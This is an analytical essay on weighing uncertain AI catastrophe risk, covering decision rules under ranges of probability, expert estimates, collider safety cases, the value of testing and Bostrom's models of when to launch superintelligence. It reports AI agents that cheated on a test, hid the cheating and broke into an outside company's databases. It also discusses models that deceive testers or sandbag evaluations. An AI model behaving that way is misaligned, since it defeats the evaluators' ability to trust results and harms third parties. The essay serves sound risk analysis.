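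A player with several dollars should still try the box. If she wins the first play, her estimate of the chance of a payout rises to 0.6, and each further dollar should return $1.20 on average. If she loses, it falls to about 0.33 and she can walk away. The first play costs her ten cents on average, but it has a 45% chance of giving her reason to continue, so it is worthwhile if she has at least three dollars to spend. Ordinary probability is enough for all of this, even for the possibility that Chapman is lying. If she is 80% sure of his description and assumes that a lie would mean no payouts at all, her estimate becomes 0.8 × 0.45, or 0.36.

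Someone who decides by expected value whether to take a single irreversible step can replace a spread of probabilities, such as the blue box's 0 to 0.9, with its average. As one of Chapman's readers points out, for a choice made only once, a box that has either a 20% or a 30% chance of holding a diamond, with equal confidence in each, is as good as a box with a 25% chance.

The black box has runes carved on its front, and Chapman says only that he finds it interesting. It might pay $2. It might also open to show a collection of fossils, write the player a love poem based on the DNA she left on the coin, or sprout six mechanical legs and jump into her lap. Chapman thinks it may be meaningless to ask for the probability that the box pays $2. To use probability, a person has to divide it among a list of outcomes, and nobody can write that list for this box. Judging how reliable the probabilities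 are would take a second layer of probabilities, and judging the second layer would take a third. Economists call this situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, and it is an extreme case of deep uncertainty.

Several readers replied that probability still works. The player can sort the possibilities under broad headings, such as paying money, playing music and exploding, and add "none of the above" for whatever she has missed. She can estimate the probability of that last heading from how often new problems have had answers she never thought of. She should raise the estimate in strange surroundings and after each surprise. Others argued that she doesn't need the list, because she only has to judge whether putting in a coin is more likely to help or hurt her, and what she knows about Chapman gives her some evidence about that.

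Forecasters use such a catch-all. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander allows for very late dates for advanced AI partly because he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything". But a catch-all measures only how often surprises happen, and the decision about a box depends on how bad they are. Suppose the player has handled 100 strange devices and 30 surprised her, none of them fatally. She can reasonably put the chance of another surprise at 30%. But thirty nonfatal surprises are consistent with up to about a 10% chance that the next one is deadly, so the readers' method gives her only a range for the risk of death from the black box, from zero to about 3%.

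### Deciding with a range

Daniel Ellsberg's experiment, which Chapman connects with the blue box, suggests that people already treat some probabilities as ranges. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, as if black had less than one chance in three. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if black had more than one chance in three. No single probability fits both choices, but both make sense if people give black a range from zero to two thirds and judge each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning.

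In the running example, the present world is worth 100 and a safe opening would raise it to 150, so the break-even probability is one third. Suppose reasonable estimates of the risk run from 1% to 50%. Opening the box has an expected value of 148.5 at the low end and 75 at the high end, compared with 100 for leaving it shut. Opening is better on some estimates and worse on others, so expected value alone isn't enough to decide whether to open the box.

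The owner needs a further rule, and the common ones give different answers. Under a permissive rule, he may choose either option, since each is best on some reasonable estimate. Under a cautious rule, he compares the lowest expected value of each option, 75 for opening the box and 100 for keeping it shut, and keeps it shut. The cautious rule is milder than maximin, which ignores probabilities. If the estimates ran only from 1% to 10%, the lowest expected value of opening would be 135, and the cautious rule would allow it. A compromise rule uses a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest expected values, and favours opening unless the lowest gets more than about two thirds of the weight.

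He could also go back to an average. Spreading his confidence evenly between 1% and 50% gives a risk of 25.5%, which makes opening worth about 112. If he instead treats each doubling of the risk as equally likely, the average is about 12.5% and opening is worth 131. Both averages favour opening, but they depend on how he spreads his confidence, and he has no evidence for either way of doing it.

Ranges also cause trouble when choices come one after another. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines two bets on the same claim. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Suppose someone's estimate of the claim's probability runs from 10% to 80%. The permissive rule allows her to turn down both bets, and the cautious rule requires her to if she looks at them separately, even though the two together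 pay $5 whether or not the claim is true. Anyone who decides with ranges should therefore consider related choices as a group.

Often, though, a wide range does no harm. The highest acceptable risk for the passenger in the taxi was about one in four million, so he should refuse at any estimate between 1% and 50%, and a better estimate would not change his decision. The width matters only if the break-even probability falls inside the range. Even then, only some ways of narrowing the range would settle the decision. In the running example, it would be enough to rule out everything above 30%, but not to rule out everything below 20%.

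Leaving the box shut may also carry an uncertain risk. Suppose the outside danger that a safe opening would remove has a probability between zero and 40%. The lowest expected value of leaving the box shut is then 60, below the 75 for opening, so the cautious rule recommends opening.

The philosopher Huw Price argues that decision makers have to work with rough estimates whenever doing nothing is itself one of the options. His example in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned put it at about 1 in 100. Neither group had many launches to count. The shuttles flew 135 missions in all and lost two crews, which is close to the engineers' rate, so even a rough estimate can be far more accurate than the alternative.

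Price concludes that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk from AI that threatens the species. That is a reasonable test for whether a danger deserves study, but as a limit on what risk to accept, it leaves out the size of the benefit. A far larger risk would be acceptable under Jones's model.

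### Cowen and Alexander

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen regards AI as something close to the black box and argues that the world should open it. Nobody at the start of the printing press or the age of fossil fuels had much idea what would follow, he writes, and nobody can foresee the longer-term results of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also argues that people tend to become more pessimistic the longer they discuss the danger, because destruction is easier to describe than how a changed world would hold together.

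Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain about its landing. He replies that "ongoing stasis" isn't an option, because Americans' decades of relative safety without radical technological change are ending whatever they decide. Going ahead at least brings cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks and a longer period of American leadership. Waiting would leave China to face the same problem, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement. He supports work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and has paid for some of it.

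Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The mistake he saw, which he called the safe uncertainty fallacy, is to reason that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He tried three other versions of the argument, looking for a better one.

One version of the argument starts from a low base rate, because a hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of farming have failed to kill humanity. Alexander answers that a more intelligent human species has followed an earlier one about a dozen times, and each time the earlier one disappeared. The base rate is about 0% if AI is grouped with the inventions and about 100% if it is grouped with the more intelligent species. In another version, a hundred things might happen and extinction is only one of them, so it seems to have a 1% chance. Alexander imagines a starship a hundred miles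 long approaching Earth. Its crew might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, or they might be long dead, but thinking up more explanations does not make the ship any safer. The last version is that people should treat the danger as zero because nobody has proved it. Alexander compares this to doctors who dismissed the idea that the new coronavirus could spread between people because no study had yet shown it.

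Alexander estimated a 33% chance of human extinction from AI and complained that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%. The complaint is fair, because if every outcome is remote, calling extinction remote gives no reason to worry about it less than any other outcome, let alone ignore it.

But Cowen's conclusion doesn't rest on that step alone. He expects a great deal of disruption, with the good considerably outweighing the bad, and never claims that all will be fine. His argument about stasis is a version of the point that keeping the box shut is dangerous too, and Alexander's reply doesn't address it. The argument's weakness is that it relies on forecasts. Cowen has to predict that the benefits will be immense, that a Chinese system would be no safer and that no agreement is possible, after saying that nobody can predict even the medium-term results of such a technology.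 If that uncertainty is a good enough reason to dismiss the estimates of catastrophe, it is also a good enough reason to dismiss the predicted benefits. Even if the old stability is ending, people still have some choice about how fast to leave it.

Alexander also goes too far when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. He can't give 50% each to the claims that the starship's crew are traders, that they are missionaries and that they are dead, since at most one of these can be true. The result depends on how he divides up the possibilities, which was his own objection to counting scenarios. His 33% for AI has to come from assessing the particular case.

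Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* records that Cowen answered the criticism and Alexander replied, partly about whether Alexander had misunderstood the original post. Cowen also complained that nobody had produced a formal model of how AI would end the world. In Marginal Revolution's *From the comments, on AI safety* (2023), Richard Ngo, then on OpenAI's governance team, agreed that people working on alignment had written too few formal papers but doubted that a model would shed much light. He wanted to show that the idea of AI systems seeking power against human wishes was a credible scientific hypothesis, which he thought would be enough to make further investigation a priority. A model would show which assumptions most affect the answer, but somebody would still have to supply the numbers.

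By 2026 Cowen was asking people worried about AI for predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, observes that people concerned about safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in Nvidia. This advice is consistent with their fears, because somebody who expects AI to become very powerful should expect its suppliers to do well until a disaster, and no investment pays out after human extinction. Market prices are therefore a poor test of the prediction of extinction.

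### When the calculation may be wrong

Sometimes experts do produce a number, and it is reassuringly tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a number is the probability of disaster if the experts' argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

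In their worked example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks very solid, so a reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at only one in a thousand. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the chance of a catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The second half of the formula, the chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens, is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. The total is just above that, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

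The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on studies of retracted biomedical papers, that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left an important reaction involving lithium out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars through a calculation error, because one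 piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Extra uncertainty could lower a middling estimate of risk as easily as raise it, but a one-in-a-billion estimate has almost no room to fall. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance that AI will destroy humanity, and a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and a 10% chance of disaster if it is. The reader's estimate should be about 81%. An estimate of 10% hardly changes either way unless the argument behind it is quite likely to be wrong.

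The weak part of the method is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. This is roughly what a person would have believed without the argument, and the formula doesn't help estimate it. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since no one can prove that it won't end the world. They answer that there is no plausible way it could, so not dropping it seems equally likely to end the world and the two chances cancel. Many experts can describe a plausible way for an AI system meant to outperform people at nearly everything to cause a disaster. The chance of disaster without a safety argument is therefore larger for such a system, and a tiny estimate is much harder to defend than it is for a pencil.

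### The first atomic test and the colliders

The wartime study of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere was an argument of this kind, though it contained no probability. As Kent describes it, the physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen in the air to sustain a chain reaction, and that a reaction consuming the whole atmosphere was less likely still. They judged steam thrown up from the oceans to be less dangerous than the nitrogen. They also acknowledged that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and that their argument lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

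In the formula's terms, they showed that P(X | A) was close to zero but warned that P(not A) was not. Castle Bravo makes the warning look sensible, since the same laboratory misjudged a bomb's power by a factor of about two or more nine years after the first test. Whether an error of that size would have mattered in 1945 depends on how far the atmosphere was from igniting, because a large safety margin, unlike a small calculated probability, protects against mistakes.

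Half a century later, physicists had to rule out a disaster at the Brookhaven collider. It could happen only if strange matter, a hypothetical substance, was stable, small negatively charged lumps of it were possible, and the collider produced them. Kent thinks it plausible that such lumps would then survive and convert ordinary matter until they had consumed the Earth. Theorists had convincing arguments against the first three conditions. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it.

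Two groups used evidence like this to calculate upper limits on the risk. Kent stresses that these were limits and not estimates. The evidence showed only that the risk could not be much above a certain figure, and the true risk may well have been zero. He proposes testing such a limit by asking whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was exactly that high.

The groups' statements failed this test badly. One group first wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 over the collider's life left "a comfortable margin of error". The other claimed to have shown that running the collider for 500 million years would be safe, but its limit of about two in a billion per year would allow a chance of about 63% that the collider destroyed the Earth in that time. The first group withdrew its reassurances after Kent objected. Kent understood that the US government had by then approved the experiments,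 partly because of the original paper, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

Ord and colleagues add that the second group's paper needed around 30 steps to reach its limit on the risk. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far more than the limit it was meant to support. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found an actual flaw. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe a destroyed planet. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

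CERN's Large Hadron Collider raised a further worry about black holes, and its safety analysis was better designed. It made three arguments, each of which matters only if the one before it fails. The first was that any black holes would evaporate at once. The second was that if they didn't, they would be unable to shed their electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. The third was that if they were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would long ago have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

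Ord and colleagues praised this analysis but did not think it should be the final word. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety case had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no reason to assume it was that low without further argument. A physicist could offer such an argument, at least for strange matter at Brookhaven. If each of the three conditions had one chance in ten of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the probability of disaster would be no more than 0.1%, even without the evidence from the Moon. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate the kind of argument Ord and colleagues wanted.

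Below a certain point, it makes little difference how small a claimed probability is. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal study of the collider cases, reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the black hole analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so at 10^-40 all the remaining risk comes from the chance of a mistake. Further reassurance could come from an independent argument or a second team repeating the work, but not from an even smaller number.

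AI developers can copy the layered design and the independent checks, but they have no equivalent of the cosmic rays, because frontier models have no natural counterpart that has existed for billions of years.

### Estimates for AI

Most published estimates for AI are judgements by individuals, and they cover different events over different periods. A March episode of the SSC Podcast (2023), which reads out Alexander's essays, listed some of them. The philosopher William MacAskill gave 3%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano 10 to 20%, and the forecaster Eli Lifland 35%. People working on alignment averaged about 30%. Holden Karnofsky gave 50% for a somewhat different question, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate appeared to be above 90%.

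The heads and staff of AI companies have also given figures. At an Axios event in September 2025, Dario Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. That covers more than extinction, so it is not directly comparable with Alexander's 33%. A year later Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the danger from AI at over 10%.

Surveys and tournaments define the event more carefully. The forecasting tournament that Clancy used for biology also covered AI, and Katja Grace's research group has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The table gives median answers from 2022.

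| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters") | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
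| AI researchers in Grace's survey | AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 5% |
| AI researchers in Grace's survey | The same outcome, because people cannot control AI | 10% |

The last two rows should worry anyone who wants to put these numbers into a formula. The median is twice as high for the question about losing control of AI, even though that is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Different researchers answered the two questions, and the wording seems to explain the difference. The specialists in the tournament had studied the subject more closely than the superforecasters, but people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to specialise in its dangers. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and no record shows how well they forecast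 as far ahead as the end of the century. Both groups answered before ChatGPT appeared.

The figures fall on both sides of most break-even points. Every median in the table is below the one-third limit of the running example. Lifland's and Yudkowsky's estimates are above it, as is Karnofsky's on a somewhat different question, and Alexander's is almost equal to it. Jones's limit of 4.9% for fast growth falls between the superforecasters' estimates and most of the others, and the researchers' 5% is almost equal to it. All the figures cover AI as a whole over decades, not the release of one particular model, and they take into account whatever precautions the forecaster expects people to take.

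### The case against the numbers

An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that talk of "p(doom)", slang for the estimated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, is not making anyone wiser. Its two writers claim no expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental apocalypse. They learned from climate change and nuclear power to ask how a disaster would actually happen and what assumptions lie behind a risk estimate that looks precise. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and the useful remedies are more ordinary than either side expects.

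The essay takes as an example a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, on whether AI could cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war as a cause of extinction because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though a war could kill hundreds of millions or billions. It did not rule out that AI could secretly manufacture powerful greenhouse gases on a vast scale. The essay asks why an AI able to take over that much industry could not also build more warheads. It also argues that extinction is the wrong standard for judging safety, since a nuclear war started with the help of AI would be unthinkable even if some people survived.

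A broader definition of catastrophe would change the calculation but wouldn't necessarily make it more reassuring. It includes more events, so p goes up, by a factor of four or more between the two definitions in the tournament. The average loss goes down, because people can rebuild after some of those events. For anyone who counts many future generations, the difference between billions of deaths and extinction is enormous, and dropping the distinction would hide it.

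The writers also call the idea of misaligned AI incoherent, because people apply it both to a model that follows a harmful instruction and to one that breaks the rules to complete a task, and because humans disagree about what a model should be aligned with. The writers see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. They argue that every well-known incident came from models in training or testing, often with safeguards turned off, and they compare these incidents to test flights that push an aircraft to its limits. The comparison is less reassuring in the case they discuss most, in which OpenAI's agents cheated on a test in 2026, hid the cheating and broke into the databases of Hugging Face, a company outside the test. The writers attribute this to habits that training had rewarded, not to any will of the agents' own. That explanation is plausible,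 but the break-in does the same damage to the company whether or not it is correct.

Their demand for pathways would improve the estimates. A forecaster who has to describe how an AI would obtain a pathogen, for instance, makes claims that biologists can check one at a time. But nobody can list every pathway, just as nobody can list everything the black box might do, and ruling out the known routes to disaster would not show that the others are unlikely. People who avoid numbers also still have to judge likelihood. The writers call some scenarios plausible and others far-fetched, and anyone who plans safeguards on that basis has to decide how unlikely "far-fetched" is. The philosopher's essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* raises a similar question about other philosophers who confidently dismiss the risk from AI. They might believe that the risk is negligible, or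 that people should ignore it even though it isn't. Evidence could change the first belief, while the second is a choice about how much danger to accept. A critic who gives no number can leave it unclear which of the two he holds.

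## Waiting, testing and opening in stages

Besides opening the box or leaving it shut for good, its owner can keep it shut for now, find out more about the contents, and decide later.

### Keeping the choice open

In the running example, the present world is worth 100 and a safe opening adds 50. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, opening the box has an expected value of 135, which is 35 more than never opening it. Now suppose that an X-ray next year will show for certain whether the box is dangerous. If the owner waits, there is a 90% chance that he learns the box is safe and opens it, for a world worth 150, and a 10% chance that he learns it is dangerous and leaves it shut, keeping the world worth 100. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 145, which is 10 more than opening the box today.

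Those 10 units are the option value of the closed box, which is the value of still being able to choose whether to open it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the general point in 1974 while considering decisions such as whether to build on wild land, and Claude Henry reached it independently that year. If an act can't be undone and more information is coming, a person who compares the act only with never acting will act too often. Even someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average outcome should require a higher expected benefit from an irreversible act than from a reversible one, because after a reversible act she can still use what she learns.

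Waiting has no option value if the owner will learn nothing, or if nothing he might learn would change his decision. Waiting is worthwhile only if its option value exceeds the loss from the delay. If a year without the contents would mean losing more than 10 units, he should open the box today.

### What a test is worth

Real tests make mistakes. For example, a test might flag 80% of dangerous boxes but also 10% of safe ones. Among 1,000 boxes with a 10% risk, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test flags 80 of the dangerous boxes and 90 of the safe ones, and it passes the other 20 dangerous boxes and 810 safe ones. A box that passes therefore has a risk of 20/830, or about 2.4%. That is below the break-even probability of one third, so the owner should open it. A flagged box has a risk of 80/170, or about 47%, which is above the break-even probability, so he should leave it shut.

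If he follows the test, he gets a world worth 150 in 810 cases out of 1,000, a world worth 100 in the 170 flagged cases, and nothing in the other 20. The average is 138.5, which is 3.5 more than the average from opening the box untested. This difference is the value of information, and he should run the test only if its expense and any delay together lose him no more than that.

| Risk before the test | Risk after a pass | Risk after a flag | Worth of the test |
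|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 14% | 0 |
| 10% | 2.4% | 47% | 3.5 |
| 33% | 10% | 80% | 23.3 |
| 50% | 18% | 89% | 12.5 |
| 75% | 40% | 96% | 0 |

If the prior risk is 2%, the owner should open the box even if the test flags it, and if the risk is 75%, he should leave it shut even if it passes. The test is worthless in both cases because the result can't change what he does. It has some value when the prior risk is between about 6% and 69%, and the most at one third, where without the test he would be indifferent between opening the box and leaving it shut.

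A test is most valuable when the risk is at the break-even point. For somebody whose limit is about 5%, as in Jones's model for fast growth, that means boxes with a risk of around 5%. A more accurate test is also useful over a wider range of risks. If this test flagged only 1% of safe boxes, it would be worth about 1.1 units at a prior risk of 2%.

All these figures assume that the owner acts on the test results. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) notes that the value of safety testing depends on whether decision makers are willing and able to do so. A developer who would release a model regardless of the results gains nothing by testing it.

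### What real tests miss

The example assumes that the test catches 80% of catastrophic models, but nobody knows the true share, because nobody has a set of models known to be catastrophic to try it on. If the true share is 40%, a flagged box with a prior risk of 10% has a risk of only 31%. That is below the break-even point, so the owner should open the box even when the test flags it, and the test is therefore worthless.

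Häggström uses OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, as his example of how developers evaluate a model before release. It covers four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the model's ability to act on its own. The company rates the model from low to critical in each area, takes the highest rating as the overall one, and has rules about what it may do with a model at each level. Häggström grants that no model released under such a system has caused a society-wide disaster. He thinks this is mostly because the models have not yet been capable enough to seriously challenge the tests.

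Apart from the impossibility of testing every situation, Häggström's main objection is that the method is circular. Test results are meaningful only if the model is unable or unwilling to deceive the testers, but whether it would deceive people is part of what they are trying to learn. Tests for manipulation have the same problem, because the model could manipulate the testers. OpenAI's 2025 revision of the framework lists sandbagging, in which a model pretends to be less capable than it is, as a subject to study for future tests, not as something the company already tests for. Häggström reads this as close to an admission that the present approach doesn't work.

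Deception does more damage to a test than ordinary error. In the worked example, safe models pass 90% of the time. If a dangerous model can recognise the test and behave like a safe one, it passes just as often. A pass then leaves the risk unchanged at 10%, but anyone who still assumes the test catches 80% of dangerous models will think the risk has fallen to 2.4%.

Developers don't claim that their tests cover everything. OpenAI has argued since 2023 that laboratory work cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model, and that learning from real use is therefore part of making models safe. Developers test mainly for what a model can do, and less for what it intends, because its motives hardly matter if it is too weak to cause the harm in question.

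This partly breaks Häggström's circle, because developers who test each generation in turn begin with models too weak to fake incompetence. But they still need to know when to stop trusting the results. Häggström argues that nobody can tell in advance which model will be the first to need better tests, so the sane course is to assume it is the present one. Applied strictly, this rule would block every release until better methods exist, even of models that can barely plan a few steps ahead. A milder rule would lower the assumed detection rate as models become more capable, so that a pass counts for less.

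### Two papers on the cost of delay

Bostrom has written two papers, 23 years apart, on what is lost by waiting, and they seem to give opposite advice. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the number of happy lives that very advanced technology could support across the reachable universe. Each year of delay means that some of those lives never happen, and on plausible assumptions the loss is enormous. Bostrom still concludes that a utilitarian should maximise safety rather than speed, where safety means the probability that humanity eventually settles the universe.

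Simple arithmetic supports his view. If the future could last a billion years, a one-year delay would lose about a billionth of it, while each percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth on average. Lowering the risk by one point would therefore be worth a delay of up to ten million years.

The 2026 paper counts only people who are alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. His simplest model allows two choices, to launch it now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

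(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

so the highest acceptable risk is 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would be one third.

He then lets people wait while safety work reduces the risk. Each person has a yearly chance of death of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks continuously at a rate r. The best time to launch is

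t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately, if that comes out at zero or less. The formula is easier to understand as a level of risk. People should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), and then launch. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, that level is about 19%, and if it halves the risk every year, the level is about 3%. The starting risk affects how long it takes to get there, but not the level itself. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times, among others.

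| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety work is slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work proceeds at a moderate pace. If safety work achieves nothing, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, even at a 95% risk.

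Bostrom also cites a model from the Effective Altruism Forum (2021) about the survival of humanity rather than of individuals. It compares the one-off risk of deploying a superintelligent system with the background risk of extinction from everything else, which the system would remove. If the background risk is h per year and safety work cuts the deployment risk by a fraction r each year, the best time to deploy is when the deployment risk has fallen to h / (h + r). With h at 0.1% and r at 10%, this is just under 1%.

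The same expression explains why Bostrom's two papers differ. For people now alive, a year's delay means a 2.5% chance of dying before the cure arrives, so the acceptable risk is as high as 19%. For someone who counts the whole cosmic future, a year's delay loses about a billionth of what is at stake. If h is a billionth, the acceptable risk is about one in 100 million. Bostrom had long known that the answer depends on whom one counts. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, lists the interests of existing people as a reason for speed.

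The expression also implies, worryingly, that better safety methods could lead to a more dangerous launch when the decision-maker is in particular danger. A government that sees a 2% yearly chance of its own destruction in war would do best, by its own judgment, to deploy once the risk fell to about 16%. If researchers then published a technique that cut the risk from 30% to 10%, that government would go ahead, although the risk would still be ten times too high for humanity as a whole.

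### Disputes over the 2026 model

The short delays depend heavily on the assumption that 2.5% of people die each year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the people alive, because the world's population is fairly young. The death rate of the present generation will rise as it ages, but for a delay of a few years, 0.8% is more accurate. At that rate, the formula gives a launch threshold of about 6% risk instead of 19%. Someone who starts at a 20% risk, with safety work that cuts it by 10% a year, should then wait nearly eleven years instead of eight months.

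The 97% limit also falls if people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year, as many do. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 full-value years, and the ordinary 40 count as 18, which lowers the limit to about 44%. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be about 72%. Bostrom includes both adjustments in his later tables. With discounting alone, a system that starts at a 50% risk and improves by 1% a year should be launched after 29 years, rather than at once as in the undiscounted model.

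The model also treats deaths oddly. Bostrom says that p could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that the launch kills. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then just pass the test, since 3% of 1,400 is 42 and the average person has 40 years to lose. Hardly anybody would accept that bargain on behalf of everyone. Bostrom also concludes that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch, so a rule that gave extra weight to the worst-off would favour moving faster still. The healthy young would then bear a risk mainly for other people's benefit.

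In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström attacks the premises of Bostrom's paper. Bostrom states that he considers only existing people, which Häggström calls "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation. Häggström also objects that the model measures how long and how well people live but mostly leaves out what they want. Bostrom has a section on people's care for their families, in which old people's love for the young and young people's love for the old roughly cancel out. But it leaves out anyone not yet born, and Häggström says that he cares about future generations. He expects that the average person would think it mad to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey of that exact bargain, and some people would surely take it. His complaint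 that the paper never mentions consent doesn't depend on how people would answer. He thinks that anyone about to take the most momentous step in history should first have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's people.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied to similar criticism that he would not defend considering only existing people as the correct view. He regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks it is worth analysing separately. The paper says that it supports no particular policy. A critic in the same discussion predicted that people would quote the comparison with surgery anyway, without its assumptions. This is a fair worry about how people will use the paper, but it doesn't identify an error in the analysis.

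Another objection is that the risk accumulates if people apply this reasoning repeatedly. Suppose they agree to slow AI down only if each year of delay cuts the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point, since roughly 1% of people die each year. If they accept a 1% risk of extinction every year for the sake of faster progress, humanity has a 63% chance of being extinct after a century. The defence is that the step to superintelligence happens only once, and if it succeeds, there are few deaths left to prevent and so no reason to take the risk again. This is right within Bostrom's model, where the launch is a single event. It is less reassuring if AI keeps improving without ever reaching superintelligence, and each new system brings slightly better medicine but also adds some danger.

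### Pausing late

Bostrom's own advice is more cautious than a reader might infer from the 97% figure. In a more detailed model, he divides the time before launch into two periods. The first lasts until somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that roughly matches people across most mental work. The second is a deliberate pause between building AGI and fully deploying it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In his scenarios the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

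If AGI is five years away, and safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until then, the best pause is about four months for a starting risk of 5%, nine months for 20% and sixteen months for 50%. If people could also speed up the first stage, the best plan at a 20% risk would follow his slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth." They would reach AGI immediately, pause for sixteen months, and launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would have.

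The plan depends on the burst of progress, for which Bostrom gives sensible reasons but no measurements. If examining the real system taught researchers little, hurrying towards it would have given up years of safety work for nothing. The plan also requires a developer to stop when its product is most valuable. Bostrom notes that any lead the front-runner now has is only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses he recommends.

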